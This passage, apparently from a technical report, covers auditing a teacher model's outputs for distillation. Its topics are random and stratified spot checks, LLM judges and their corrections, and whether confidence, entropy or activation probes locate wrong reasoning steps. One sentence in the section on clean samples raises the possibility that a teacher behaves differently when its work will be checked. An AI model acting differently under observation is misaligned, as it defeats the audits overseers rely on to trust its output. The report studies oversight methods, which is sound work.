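If each flawed solution has four wrong steps, all 15 solutions checked are correct 46% of the time. When one step is wrong, other steps in the same solution are more likely to be wrong too, so checking another step there adds less information than checking one from a different solution. Here the estimated step error rate has 3.8 times the variance it would have if errors were independent, so the 300 steps give the developer about as much information as 78 independent ones.

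The usual remedy is to compute the interval with the solution, or the problem, as the unit. Theron had several solutions to each problem and got his intervals by resampling whole problems. Another option is to draw 300 steps from 300 different solutions. Each step then has a 1% chance of being wrong however the errors cluster, and the chance of finding at least one error is back to 95%. But this takes more reading, because a checker usually needs the earlier steps to understand the one drawn. On average the checker would read nine or ten earlier steps for each step drawn, or over 3,000 steps in all.

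Whole solutions can share an error too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company withdrew three of them a day later because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. A random sample of 59 papers would have had only a 23% chance of including at least one of the three. When a spot check finds an error, everything that might share its cause is worth checking. Those follow-up items are not random, so they shouldn't count towards the estimated error rate.

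### Stratified sampling

A simple random sample can easily miss a problem in a small topic. Suppose the 10,000 solutions cover 20 topics equally, and the teacher gets a tenth of the conditional probability problems wrong but everything else right. Then only 50 solutions are wrong, and a random sample of 300 misses all of them 22% of the time.

Stratified sampling divides the data into groups, called strata, and draws a set number of items from each. The overall error rate is the weighted average

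$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

where W_h is stratum h's share of the data and p̂_h is the error rate in the sample from it. This guarantees some coverage of every topic, but assurance about each topic separately is expensive. Fifteen clean checks per topic, 300 in all, leave an upper limit of 18% on each one. Getting that down to 5% takes 59 checks per topic, or 1,180 in total. And with 20 separate limits, each at 95% confidence, there is a fair chance that at least one is wrong. For 95% confidence that all 20 hold at once, a cautious calculation gives 117 checks per topic.

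*SynthAVE* (2026) describes an audit of this kind for online shops' product data that a language model had labelled. A panel of other models agreed with 88.9% of the labels and disputed the rest. About 67% of the disputed labels were wrong. If every agreed label were right, overall accuracy would be 92.6%. Experts checked a sample of the agreed labels too. They overturned none of the 100 that the panel had backed unanimously and 12 of the 300 that only a majority had backed. Weighting each group by its size brings overall accuracy down to 90.5%.

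The unanimous labels made up over a third of the data. Checks on 100 of them found no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. A 3% rate would lower the accuracy by another 1.1 points. For the split labels, 12 errors in 300 checks give an exact interval of 2.1% to 6.9% for the error rate. The audit was still worth doing, because without it the developers would have had no estimate of the error rate among the unanimous labels.

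### Checking suspicious items more often

A developer who has some sign of trouble, such as hesitation by the teacher, can check suspicious items at a higher rate. The raw share of errors in the sample is then too high, so each error has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

N is the number of items in the dataset, e_i is 1 if item i is wrong and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the probability that the sample includes item i. Suppose a signal marks 1,000 of 10,000 solutions as suspicious, and the developer checks 100 of those and 200 of the other 9,000. Each error found in the suspicious group then counts as 10 errors, and each error found in the other group counts as 45. If the checks find 20 errors among the suspicious solutions and 2 among the rest, the estimate is 200 + 90 = 290 wrong solutions, or 2.9%.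 Without weighting, the estimate would be 22 out of 300, or 7.3%.

Whether this beats uniform sampling depends on how good the signal is and how heavily the developer relies on it. The table gives the number of uniform random checks that would be equally precise. In the "useful signal" column, 20% of the suspicious solutions and 1% of the others are wrong. In the last column, 2.9% of the solutions in each group are wrong.

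| How the 300 checks are split | Useful signal | Useless signal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 suspicious, 200 others | 502 | 241 |
| 200 suspicious, 100 others | 319 | 123 |

Using two thirds of the checks on suspicious items gains almost nothing even when the signal that flags them is good, and wastes more than half of the sample's value when the signal is useless. Most of the uncertainty comes from the large group of items that don't look suspicious.

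*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) studies the general version of this problem, in which every item can have its own selection probability. It builds on *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024), which proposed labelling mainly the items where a model is uncertain. The variance of the estimate includes the model's squared error on each item divided by that item's selection probability. A confident error therefore adds a lot of variance, because the error is large and the item is unlikely to be selected. In a test on opinion survey data with a model that had trained on few examples and judged its own uncertainty badly, uncertainty-based sampling gave noisier estimates than uniform sampling.

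Their remedy is to mix the two schemes. In the simplest version, the selection probability is

$$\pi^{(\rho)}(x) = (1-\rho)\,\pi(x) + \rho\,\frac{n}{N}$$

where π(x) is the original uncertainty-based probability. The method picks the mixing weight ρ that gives the lowest estimated variance, with an allowance for mistakes in that estimate. Li and colleagues prove that with the best ρ, which a developer can find given enough data, the result is at least as precise as either scheme alone. For a teacher that makes confident errors, the uniform part of the mixture is essential.

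*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a cruder strategy of checking only the items with the lowest confidence. The other items then have no chance of being selected, and no weighting can correct for their absence. A developer who audits this way may find plenty of errors to fix, but can't estimate how many remain.

### Stopping early

A fixed sample size wastes checks when the answer is clear early, but stopping whenever the results look good is unsafe. If 1% of solutions are wrong, a developer who responds to each failed audit by drawing another 299 solutions from the same data has a 22% chance of getting an error-free sample within five tries.

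A sequential test avoids this by fixing the stopping rule in advance. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, starts from an acceptable error rate p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁. The developer keeps a running total, to which each item adds

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}\ \text{ if it is wrong, or }\ \ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\ \text{ if it is correct}$$

Suppose p₀ is 0.5%, p₁ is 2%, and the risks of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the data are each set at 5%. Each error then adds 1.39 to the running total, and each correct item subtracts 0.015. The developer rejects the data if the total reaches 2.94 and accepts it if the total reaches −2.94. With no errors, acceptance takes 194 checks. Each error adds about 92 checks to that number, and three errors within the first 82 checks lead to rejection.

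### Language models as checkers

Experts' time is expensive, so developers often have a language model do the checking. Theron tested one such judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 mathematics solutions in which people had already marked any errors. Given the reference solution to each problem, the judge identified the step with the first error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and correctly found no error in 97 of 100 clean ones.

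Those figures sound reassuring, but their practical meaning depends on how common errors are. Suppose a judge catches 85% of wrong solutions and flags 3% of correct ones, and 1% of 10,000 solutions are wrong. It catches 85 of the 100 wrong solutions and also flags 297 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only 85 of its 382 flags, or 22%, are right. In general,

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

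where s is the share of wrong items that the judge catches and f is the share of correct items that it flags. With the same judge, 60% of flags are right if 5% of the solutions are wrong, and 88% are right if 20% are.

The 22% is very uncertain. Three false alarms in 100 clean solutions are compatible with a false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 8.5%, which would put the share of flags that are correct between 58% and 9%. Theron also checked 30 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed on the exact step in 28. But all 30 solutions had wrong final answers, so this check couldn't measure how often the judge flags correct solutions.

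Flags that are mostly wrong can still be useful for filtering. Throwing out all 382 flagged solutions would discard 297 good ones, but would leave only 15 wrong ones among the remaining 9,618, an error rate of 0.16%. However, those 15 are the errors the judge failed to detect, and they may well have something in common.

Jiang and colleagues show how much judges can differ on the same material. The table gives the share of steps each checker called wrong, excluding undecided ones. The clinician checked 150 steps without knowing which model wrote them.

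| Checker | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.3% | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| GLM-4-32B | 6.9% | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Clinician | 2.4% | 27.4% | 40.7% |

All three checkers ranked the teacher first and the trained student last, so the ranking is fairly secure, but the error rates are not. A developer who wanted to know whether fewer than 5% of the teacher's steps were wrong would conclude that they were from the clinician's checks, but not from either model's. The clinician's figure of 2.4% is also uncertain, since the 150 steps covered all three columns and the teacher's rate must depend on very few errors.

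Other recent audits have the same difficulty. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a seemingly random problem with model-written course reviews, each meant to express certain opinions on certain topics.

GPT-5.2, instructed to be strict, checked 250 of the 10,000 reviews. It found all the intended topics in 59% of them and all the intended opinions in only 21%. With a single strict judge, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from the reviews and how much from the strictness. *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026) describes an automated audit of 10,985 model-written scam conversations that led to 439 corrected labels, about 4%. A broader set of rules then produced another 5,734 findings, which have not yet been sorted into real errors and false alarms.

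A judge may also share the errors it is meant to find. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines 400,000 labelled documents with a standard error detector, which trains a model on the labels and looks for labels that disagree with the model's predictions. The labelling errors were frequent and systematic, so the model learned them and confidently predicted the wrong labels. A judge that learned from the same sources as the teacher could fail in the same way.

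### Correcting the judge with a few true labels

If a developer knows how often the judge errs in each direction, simple algebra turns the share of flagged items into an error rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the notation used here, it is

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

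In the example, the judge flags 3.82% of the solutions, and (0.0382 − 0.03) / (0.85 − 0.03) gives the true error rate of 1%. The estimate is very sensitive to f when errors are rare. If the judge actually flags 4% of correct solutions but the developer assumes 3%, the estimate is 2.2%. If it actually flags 2%, the estimate is below zero.

Lee and colleagues therefore give an interval that includes the uncertainty in s and f. If s and f were measured on 100 wrong and 100 correct solutions, the standard error of the estimate would be about 2.1 percentage points, however many solutions the judge graded. Checking 200 random solutions directly would give a standard error of 0.7 points. When a teacher is rarely wrong, expert labels are better used to check its solutions directly than to calibrate a judge this way.

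Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judge's verdicts on a large set of items and subtract the judge's average error, which they measure on a small random sample with true labels:

$$\hat p_{PP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j) - Y_j\bigr)$$

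Here f(X) is 1 if the judge flags an item, and Y is 1 if the item is wrong. The N items in the first sum have only the judge's verdict, and the n items in the second also have a ground-truth label. Suppose the judge flags 7.1% of 9,700 solutions. In a separate random sample of 300, it flags 21, and experts find that 15 of the 300 are wrong. The judge overstated the rate in that sample by two percentage points, so the estimate is 7.1% − 2% = 5.1%.

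The 95% interval is

$$\hat p_{PP} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where the two variances are those of the judge's error and of its verdicts. In this example it comes to about ±2.2 points, against ±2.5 points for the 300 expert labels alone. The estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, provided that the labelled items are a random sample of the same material and the judge hasn't trained on their labels.

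A poor judge can make the interval wider than it would be without one. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight λ, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the resulting estimator as

$$\hat p_{\lambda} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j-\lambda f(X_j)\bigr)$$

When λ = 0 the judge has no effect, and when λ = 1 this is the original formula. The table shows how many expert checks alone it would take to match the precision of 300 expert checks plus the example's judge (85% caught, 3% false flags) run on another 9,700 solutions.

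| Share of solutions wrong | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 379 | 566 |
| 1% | 94 | 364 |

When 1% of solutions are wrong, the untuned formula loses more than two thirds of the value of the expert labels, because the judge's false alarms outnumber the real errors. With the best λ for this case, about 0.2, nearly 10,000 judgements add as much as 64 expert checks would.

The savings also have a general limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This limit will often apply, because a teacher is often the strongest model a developer has. A judge that can see reference solutions may avoid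 the limit, but then someone has to supply one for every problem.

High agreement with experts is not enough to show that a judge is useful. If 1% of solutions are wrong, a judge that passes every one agrees with the experts 99% of the time but finds no errors.

The corrections also depend on where the labelled items come from. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates can be biased if the labelled items differ from the rest, and that the Rogan–Gladen correction can avoid this bias. This works only if the judge's two error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled items. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that any mismatch in those rates distorts the estimate more as the judge gets weaker, because the formula divides by s − f. If a judge catches 40% of errors (s) and flags 20% of correct items (f), a mistake in f shifts the corrected estimate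 by about five times as much when errors are rare.

### What a clean sample leaves open

An error rate counts a miscopied figure and a fatal drug dose equally. If exactly one of 10,000 solutions contains a dangerous error, a developer would have to check 9,500 of them at random to have a 95% chance of including it. If the developer can tell in advance which items could do serious harm, they can put those items in a separate stratum and check every one.

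A spot check also assumes that the teacher behaves the same way whether or not anyone is going to check its work.

Even an accurate estimate applies only to the material the sample came from. The problems may change later, and in on-policy distillation the text the teacher judges changes as the student learns. A teacher that does well on the student's early attempts may do worse on later ones, just as the teacher in the earlier experiments did worse after a mistaken prefix. Random checks throughout training can detect this. Suppose the error rate is normally 0.5%, and the developer raises an alarm if at least 2 of the latest 60 checks find an error. A given set of 60 checks will trigger a false alarm about 4% of the time, and will trigger the alarm 81% of the time if the error rate has risen to 5%.

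## Whether a model's confidence reveals its own wrong steps

Checking a random sample lets a developer estimate how many errors a teacher makes, but it finds only the errors in that sample. To find the rest, the developer needs a signal that is available for every item and doesn't require ground truth. The obvious candidate is the teacher's confidence, which helps only if it is lower on wrong steps than on right ones.

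### The signals

Token probability is the probability the model gave the text it wrote, usually averaged as logarithms over a step. It measures how predictable the wording was, so a correct step in unusual words can score lower than a false step in routine words.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log \pi_T(v)$$

A teacher can look more uncertain about a harmless choice of words than about an error. A teacher that gives probability 0.5 each to "so" and "thus" has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while one that gives 0.95 to a wrong digit and 0.05 to the right one has an entropy of 0.20 nats.

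To measure agreement, a developer samples the same step or answer several times and counts the matches. This exposes random errors, but a model repeats a systematic error each time and so appears certain.

Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked. Closed models don't provide the full token probabilities, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Step Matters*, so stated confidence is often the only option with them.

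A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether text is correct from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. Training a probe requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

These signals can differ considerably on the same text. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored individual reasoning steps using hidden states, token probabilities and resampling. The model QwQ-32B solved 87% of a set of competition mathematics problems, with average scores of 0.89, 0.80 and 0.79 respectively. On a set of expert questions, it got 11% right, with scores of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points, but no score fell by more than 0.19. The small drop in scores isn't necessarily a fault, because a solution with a wrong answer can consist mostly of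 correct steps.

### This step, the steps so far, and the final answer

Confidence in a partial solution can refer to three different probabilities:

$$c_k = P(\text{step } k \text{ right} \mid \text{earlier steps right})$$
$$g_k = P(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } k \text{ all right}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} c_i$$
$$v_k = P(\text{final answer right} \mid \text{text so far})$$

Suppose a model miscopies a figure at step 3 of a solution and then does the algebra correctly. Step 4 is correct in itself, but the steps so far are not all correct, and the final answer will probably be wrong unless the model corrects the error. A developer who wants to remove bad steps from training data needs a signal of whether each step is correct in itself, but most published tests measure the probability that the final answer will be right. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) deliberately predicts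 eventual success, on the grounds that in long tasks several different actions may be right at each step.

Calibrated confidence in steps, meaning confidence that matches how often the steps are right, doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in solutions either, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its problems and 80% of steps right on the other half, and always states 90% confidence. Its step confidence is calibrated, because it is right on 90% of steps overall. Multiplying that confidence over ten steps predicts that 35% of solutions will be free of errors, but the true figure is 55% because the errors all fall in the same half of the problems.

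Calibration also doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right steps from wrong ones. A teacher that is right on 99% of steps and states 99% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the other 1%. The usual measure of this separation is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct step, with ties counting as half. This teacher scores 0.5, the same as guessing. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports both calibration and AUROC for this reason.

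### Stated confidence at the first error

Theron provides the most direct test of confidence in individual steps. Four open models, with 7 to 15 billion parameters, wrote 15,200 solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. After each step, the model stated its confidence in that step and its confidence that every step so far was right.

Theron kept the problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time, so that it could have avoided its failures. His language-model judge then located the first error in 2,017 of the solutions, 231 of which still reached the right answer.

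| Model | Confidence in steps so far, at first error | Drop of 10+ points: at the error / at a matching correct step | AUROC among steps with the same number | AUROC of step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 1.6% / 1.4% | 0.537 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 8.7% / 4.1% | 0.561 | 0.708 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 0.8% / 0.3% | 0.525 | 0.739 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 0% / 0% | 0.500 | 0.706 |

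The models were almost as confident at their first error as in solutions without errors, where average confidence ranged from 95.5% to 100%. Confidence in the single step was just as high. The judge sometimes marks the wrong step as the first error, but that can't have hidden a drop, because confidence didn't drop one step before or after it either.

The last column shows that a step's number helps predict whether the step is off track, even though the number contains no information about the step's content. This is because Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track, so later steps were off track more often. For example, if all solutions have ten steps, half contain an error, and the first error is equally likely at any step, the proportion of off-track steps rises from 5% at step 1 to 50% at step 10. Ranking steps by number alone then gives an AUROC of 0.71.

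This inflates results that pool all steps. A model whose confidence drops slightly with every step, right or wrong, would appear to detect errors. Comparing only steps with the same step number removes the effect, and Llama's score falls from 0.600 to 0.561.

The labels also count correct algebra after an early mistake as an error, so they can understate how well confidence in a single step tracks whether that step is correct. The column of drops avoids this problem by comparing the first error with the same step number in a correct solution to the same problem. Llama's confidence fell 1.2 points more at the error than at the matching correct step, and the other models' fell less than half a point more.

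Theron's result applies to the confidence numbers that a model writes while it is still solving the problem. Theron didn't test token probabilities, and none of the four models had the long reasoning training that current models get.

### How often a warning must be right

Theron tested whether the models would correct themselves if something made them doubt their work. He cut flawed solutions off just after the first error, replaced both confidence figures with either 95% or 10%, and had the model finish each one eight times. He did the same with correct partial solutions. In half of the runs, he also instructed the model to re-examine its work if its confidence in the steps so far was below 50%.

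| Model | Told to re-examine? | Right answers after an error: 95% tag → 10% tag | Right answers after correct steps: 95% tag → 10% tag | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | No | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen | Yes | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama | No | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Llama | Yes | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 58.9% |

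Doubt helped when the preceding work contained an error but hurt when it was correct. The 10% tag did not identify the error, but combined with the instruction to re-examine, it worked nearly as well as a sentence naming the faulty step. That sentence led Qwen to the right answer 39.1% of the time and Llama 33.6% of the time.

The last column shows how often a warning must be right to do more good than harm. Let π be a monitor's precision, the share of its warnings that fall on real errors. If a warning raises the success rate by Δ_err after an error and lowers it by Δ_clean after correct work, the average change is

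$$\pi\,\Delta_{\text{err}} - (1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}$$

which is positive when

$$\pi > \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}}+\Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

When Llama is told to re-examine its work, a correct warning gains 15.9 points and a wrong one loses 22.8, so at least 22.8/(15.9 + 22.8), or 58.9%, of the warnings must be right to avoid a net loss. For Qwen, a monitor can still help when more than 70% of its warnings are wrong. The share that must be right is 67% to 81% for Mistral and 21% to 45% for Phi-4, though the 21% figure relies on only 18 correct partial solutions.

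These thresholds are hard to reach when errors are rare. If 1% of steps are wrong, a monitor has to be about 38 times as likely to flag a wrong step as a correct one to break even with Qwen, and about 142 times as likely with Llama. Drops in Llama's confidence were only 2.1 times as common at wrong steps as at correct ones, so at that error rate 98% of the warnings would be false.

False warnings also accumulate over a solution. In Theron's example, a monitor that flags 5% of correct steps has a 23% chance of interrupting at least one of the five correct steps before an error at step 6.

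A developer who only wants to filter training data can accept less precise warnings, because a false warning removes only one good example. The same formula applies, with Δ_err as the harm from training on a wrong item and Δ_clean as the benefit of training on a correct one. If a wrong item does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the break-even precision is 25%.

### Confidence in whole answers

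Confidence is better at predicting whether a finished answer is right. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions. Its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, and the probability of the answer's tokens reached 0.76.

How well confidence predicts a teacher's reliability depends heavily on the subject, however. In *Verify Before You Distill*, teachers answered each of 2,400 problems per subject ten times, and a verifier scored the answers. Confidence separated the problems a teacher solved at least 70% of the time from the rest with an AUROC of 0.73 in mathematics but only 0.51 in code, which is barely better than chance.

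The paper also reports results for problems that the teacher solved less than half the time. The teacher's most confident answer out of ten was wrong on 84% of these problems in code and 61% in mathematics. These figures don't show that confidence made the choice worse, because an answer picked at random would be wrong 80% of the time if the teacher solved such problems 20% of the time on average. But a developer who kept only the most confident answer to each of these problems would still train the student mostly on errors.

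### Entropy within a solution

Several distillation methods treat high entropy as a sign that the teacher is unreliable at a particular token. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* tests this on the 8 harmful and 271 harmless teacher proposals mentioned earlier. Four measures of uncertainty, three of them entropy or closely related to it, scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Position in the solution scored 0.83, and the harmful proposals were mostly near the start.

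Entropy did badly because a teacher's probability can be spread over several good continuations. A proof might start with either induction or contradiction, and the teacher's probability will be split between them whether both work or neither does.

The comparison also put entropy at a disadvantage, because the researchers selected positions where it was already high, which leaves less variation for it to explain. With only 8 harmful positions, the 95% interval for the position score runs from 0.66 to 0.95.

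They used the finding to develop position-weighted distillation, which gives early tokens less weight in the training loss and increases the weight smoothly towards the end. It requires no extra computation by the teacher. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point on AIME 2024 and 1.1 points on AIME 2025, and stayed the same on an easier benchmark.

The weighting may not suit other teachers. The test used only student solutions that reached the right answer, and the teacher could see the reference answer. In the experiments with wrong prefixes, a teacher without the answer became less reliable towards the end of incorrect solutions, so late tokens in those solutions may deserve less weight.

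Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured entropy over final answers instead of next tokens. After each step of a solution by Qwen2.5-7B, he sampled five completions and computed

$$H_k = -\sum_a \hat p_k(a)\log \hat p_k(a)$$

where p̂_k(a) is the share of completions that gave answer a. Five identical answers give an entropy of 0, and a 3–2 split gives 0.67. If entropy never rose from one step to the next, apart from a tiny tolerance, the solution was right 68.8% of the time, against 46.8% otherwise. The sample was 300 school-level problems. On 500 harder ones the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. The total fall in entropy predicted nothing, because some wrong solutions settled on their answer quickly.

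Zhao had no labels for individual steps, so his study tests whether entropy predicts eventual success, as he acknowledges. A rise in entropy at step 5 does not necessarily mean that step 5 is wrong. Entropy also does not rise when a model moves steadily towards a wrong answer, which happened in 69 of the 221 solutions that passed the test.

The same limit applies to his finding that token probability gets less well calibrated as a solution goes on. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across predictions grouped by confidence, rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. But his method of converting token probabilities to confidence gave about 0.81 for every problem at the first step, where accuracy was 63%, and that difference accounts for the initial error. Only longer solutions have an eighth step, and those probably belong to harder problems.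 If the model got about half of those problems right, the error would rise this much without any change in its confidence.

### Probes of internal activations

A model's activations may contain information about its errors that doesn't appear in its words or probabilities. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on 100 mathematics problems. On 200 new problems, it predicted a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence and 0.68 for token probability. Using only the activations at the first step gave 0.79 on a smaller set. For four other models, the probe scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on new problems.

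Much of that 0.95 may come from detecting hard problems. When Yuan and colleagues used the probe to choose among 12 attempts at each problem, its choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random attempt and 75% for a majority vote. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, and a probe that could tell right attempts from wrong ones as well as 0.95 suggests would have come much closer to that figure. The probe did give wrong attempts higher error scores than right ones on the same problem, but that comparison covered only 18 problems for this model.

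A developer could still use such a probe to find problems where it should distrust the teacher, but locating the wrong step is a different task.

Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on labelled steps, and the best probe classified about 85% of steps correctly. GPT-4o wrote the wrong steps on request, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise its style or the kinds of mistakes it invents. This test is more relevant to on-policy distillation, where the teacher also reads text that another model wrote, than to a teacher's own solutions.

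In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters continue each of their own failed solutions many times from different points. They looked for the step after which the model almost never recovered.

The probe scored 0.81 at telling right solutions from wrong ones, while a classifier that saw only features of the text, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, scored 0.77 to 0.78. At 8 billion parameters, the probe classified as right 81% of the failed solutions that a single step had derailed, compared with 47% of those from which the model could have recovered at any point. It made this mistake about as often on problems that the model almost never solved as it did on the single-step failures.

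Single probes could not find the step either. In a 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find it did no better in any of ten runs than a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through the solution. Averaging five probes beat the rule in one of two versions, so the activations may hold some information about the step's location. A better probe might exist, and the labels were rough because they came from 4 to 16 continuations at every second step. The labels also mark the point where the model lost any realistic chance of recovery, which can come later than the first false statement.

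Miao and Ungar (2026) offer a reason why stated confidence doesn't reflect what probes find in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the direction in activation space that tracked accuracy was almost unrelated to the direction that tracked stated confidence. When a model solved a problem and stated its confidence in the same response, the two directions opposed each other, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. When it only stated its confidence, the similarity was as high as +0.26.

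Theron's models solved and rated at the same time. Asking for the rating separately might have worked better, but he says this has yet to be tested. A better result would fit the earlier finding that a teacher could list real errors in a student's text when asked for a critique.

### Training a model to report doubt

Training can correct overconfidence in whole answers. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model state a confidence p after its answer, and rewarded it with 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

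$$q(2p-p^2) + (1-q)(-p^2) = 2pq - p^2$$

which is highest at p = q, so honesty pays best. On factual questions, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, 89% of the wrong answers were strongly overconfident, and afterwards 4% were.

They also trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. With a probe deciding which markers to act on, the system flagged 88.2% of wrong answers, up from 15.1% before training, and 83% of the answers it flagged were wrong. But the trained model averaged only 28.5% accuracy across six datasets, so roughly 70% of answers flagged at random would also have been wrong.

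The marker appears in the middle of the reasoning, but the rewards depend only on the final answer. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, writing it raises the expected reward when 3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q), or when q, the probability that the answer is correct, is below 57%. The marker therefore indicates that the final answer is probably wrong or close to a toss-up, and a developer shouldn't read it as marking the faulty step.

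CALIBER, a method from Finlay and colleagues, trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The first confidence should match how often the model solves the problem, and the second should match whether this particular answer is right. For a teacher model, the first confidence estimates how reliable it is on that problem. On a mathematics benchmark, CALIBER cut calibration error by 52.5% at 7 billion parameters compared with the best single-confidence method, and it also had the lowest calibration error at 30 billion.

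Both groups needed correct answers to compute the rewards. A developer can check the teacher directly on problems that have a verifier, so the training is worthwhile mainly if the calibration also holds on problems without one. CALIBER had the lowest calibration error on two of three question-answering benchmarks outside its training material. This is encouraging for the calibration of answers, but the benchmarks did not test calibration on individual steps.

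### Larger and more recent models

Overconfidence about whole tasks shrinks as models get better. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' predicted and actual success rates on command-line tasks. The predicted rate was 38 percentage points too high for Qwen3.5-9B and 13 points too high for the much stronger GLM-5.2.

Strong models differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers but was right about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test.

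Li, Yu and colleagues measured the confidence of five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, during long web-research tasks. At the last step, stated confidence predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85, better than any measure based on token probabilities. No measure exceeded 0.60 halfway through the tasks, and all were below 0.70 when the tasks were 90% complete.

They attribute the weak early signal largely to the models changing approach. On one benchmark, 87% of runs dropped a line of search at least once, so early doubt often concerned an approach the model later abandoned. The labels record whether a run eventually succeeded, so the result doesn't show whether the models noticed their wrong steps.

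No published study seems to have located the first errors in a current frontier model's own solutions and compared its confidence there with its confidence elsewhere. The closest evidence on scale comes from Phi-4, which is about twice the size of Theron's other models and better at the problems, but detected its own errors no better. That size difference is too small to extrapolate to models dozens of times larger. Better calibration on whole answers makes some improvement on steps plausible, but a developer should assume that a teacher's step confidence is uninformative until a test shows otherwise.

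Such a test takes many errors, which a good teacher rarely supplies. If a signal is useless and correct items far outnumber the m wrong ones, the standard error of its measured AUROC is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{12m}}$$

With 8 errors, a useless signal can easily score from 0.3 to 0.7. With 100 independent errors, the range narrows to 0.44–0.56, but at an error rate of 1%, finding that many takes about 10,000 random checks. Harder problems yield errors faster, but confidence may behave differently on them.

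## Gates that switch the teacher's signal on and off

Most gates on the teacher's signal fit one formula:

$$L = \sum_t \left[g_t\,d_t + (1-g_t)\,f_t\right]$$

Here d_t is the usual distillation loss at token t, f_t is whatever replaces it, and g_t is the gate, which is 1 when open and 0 when shut.

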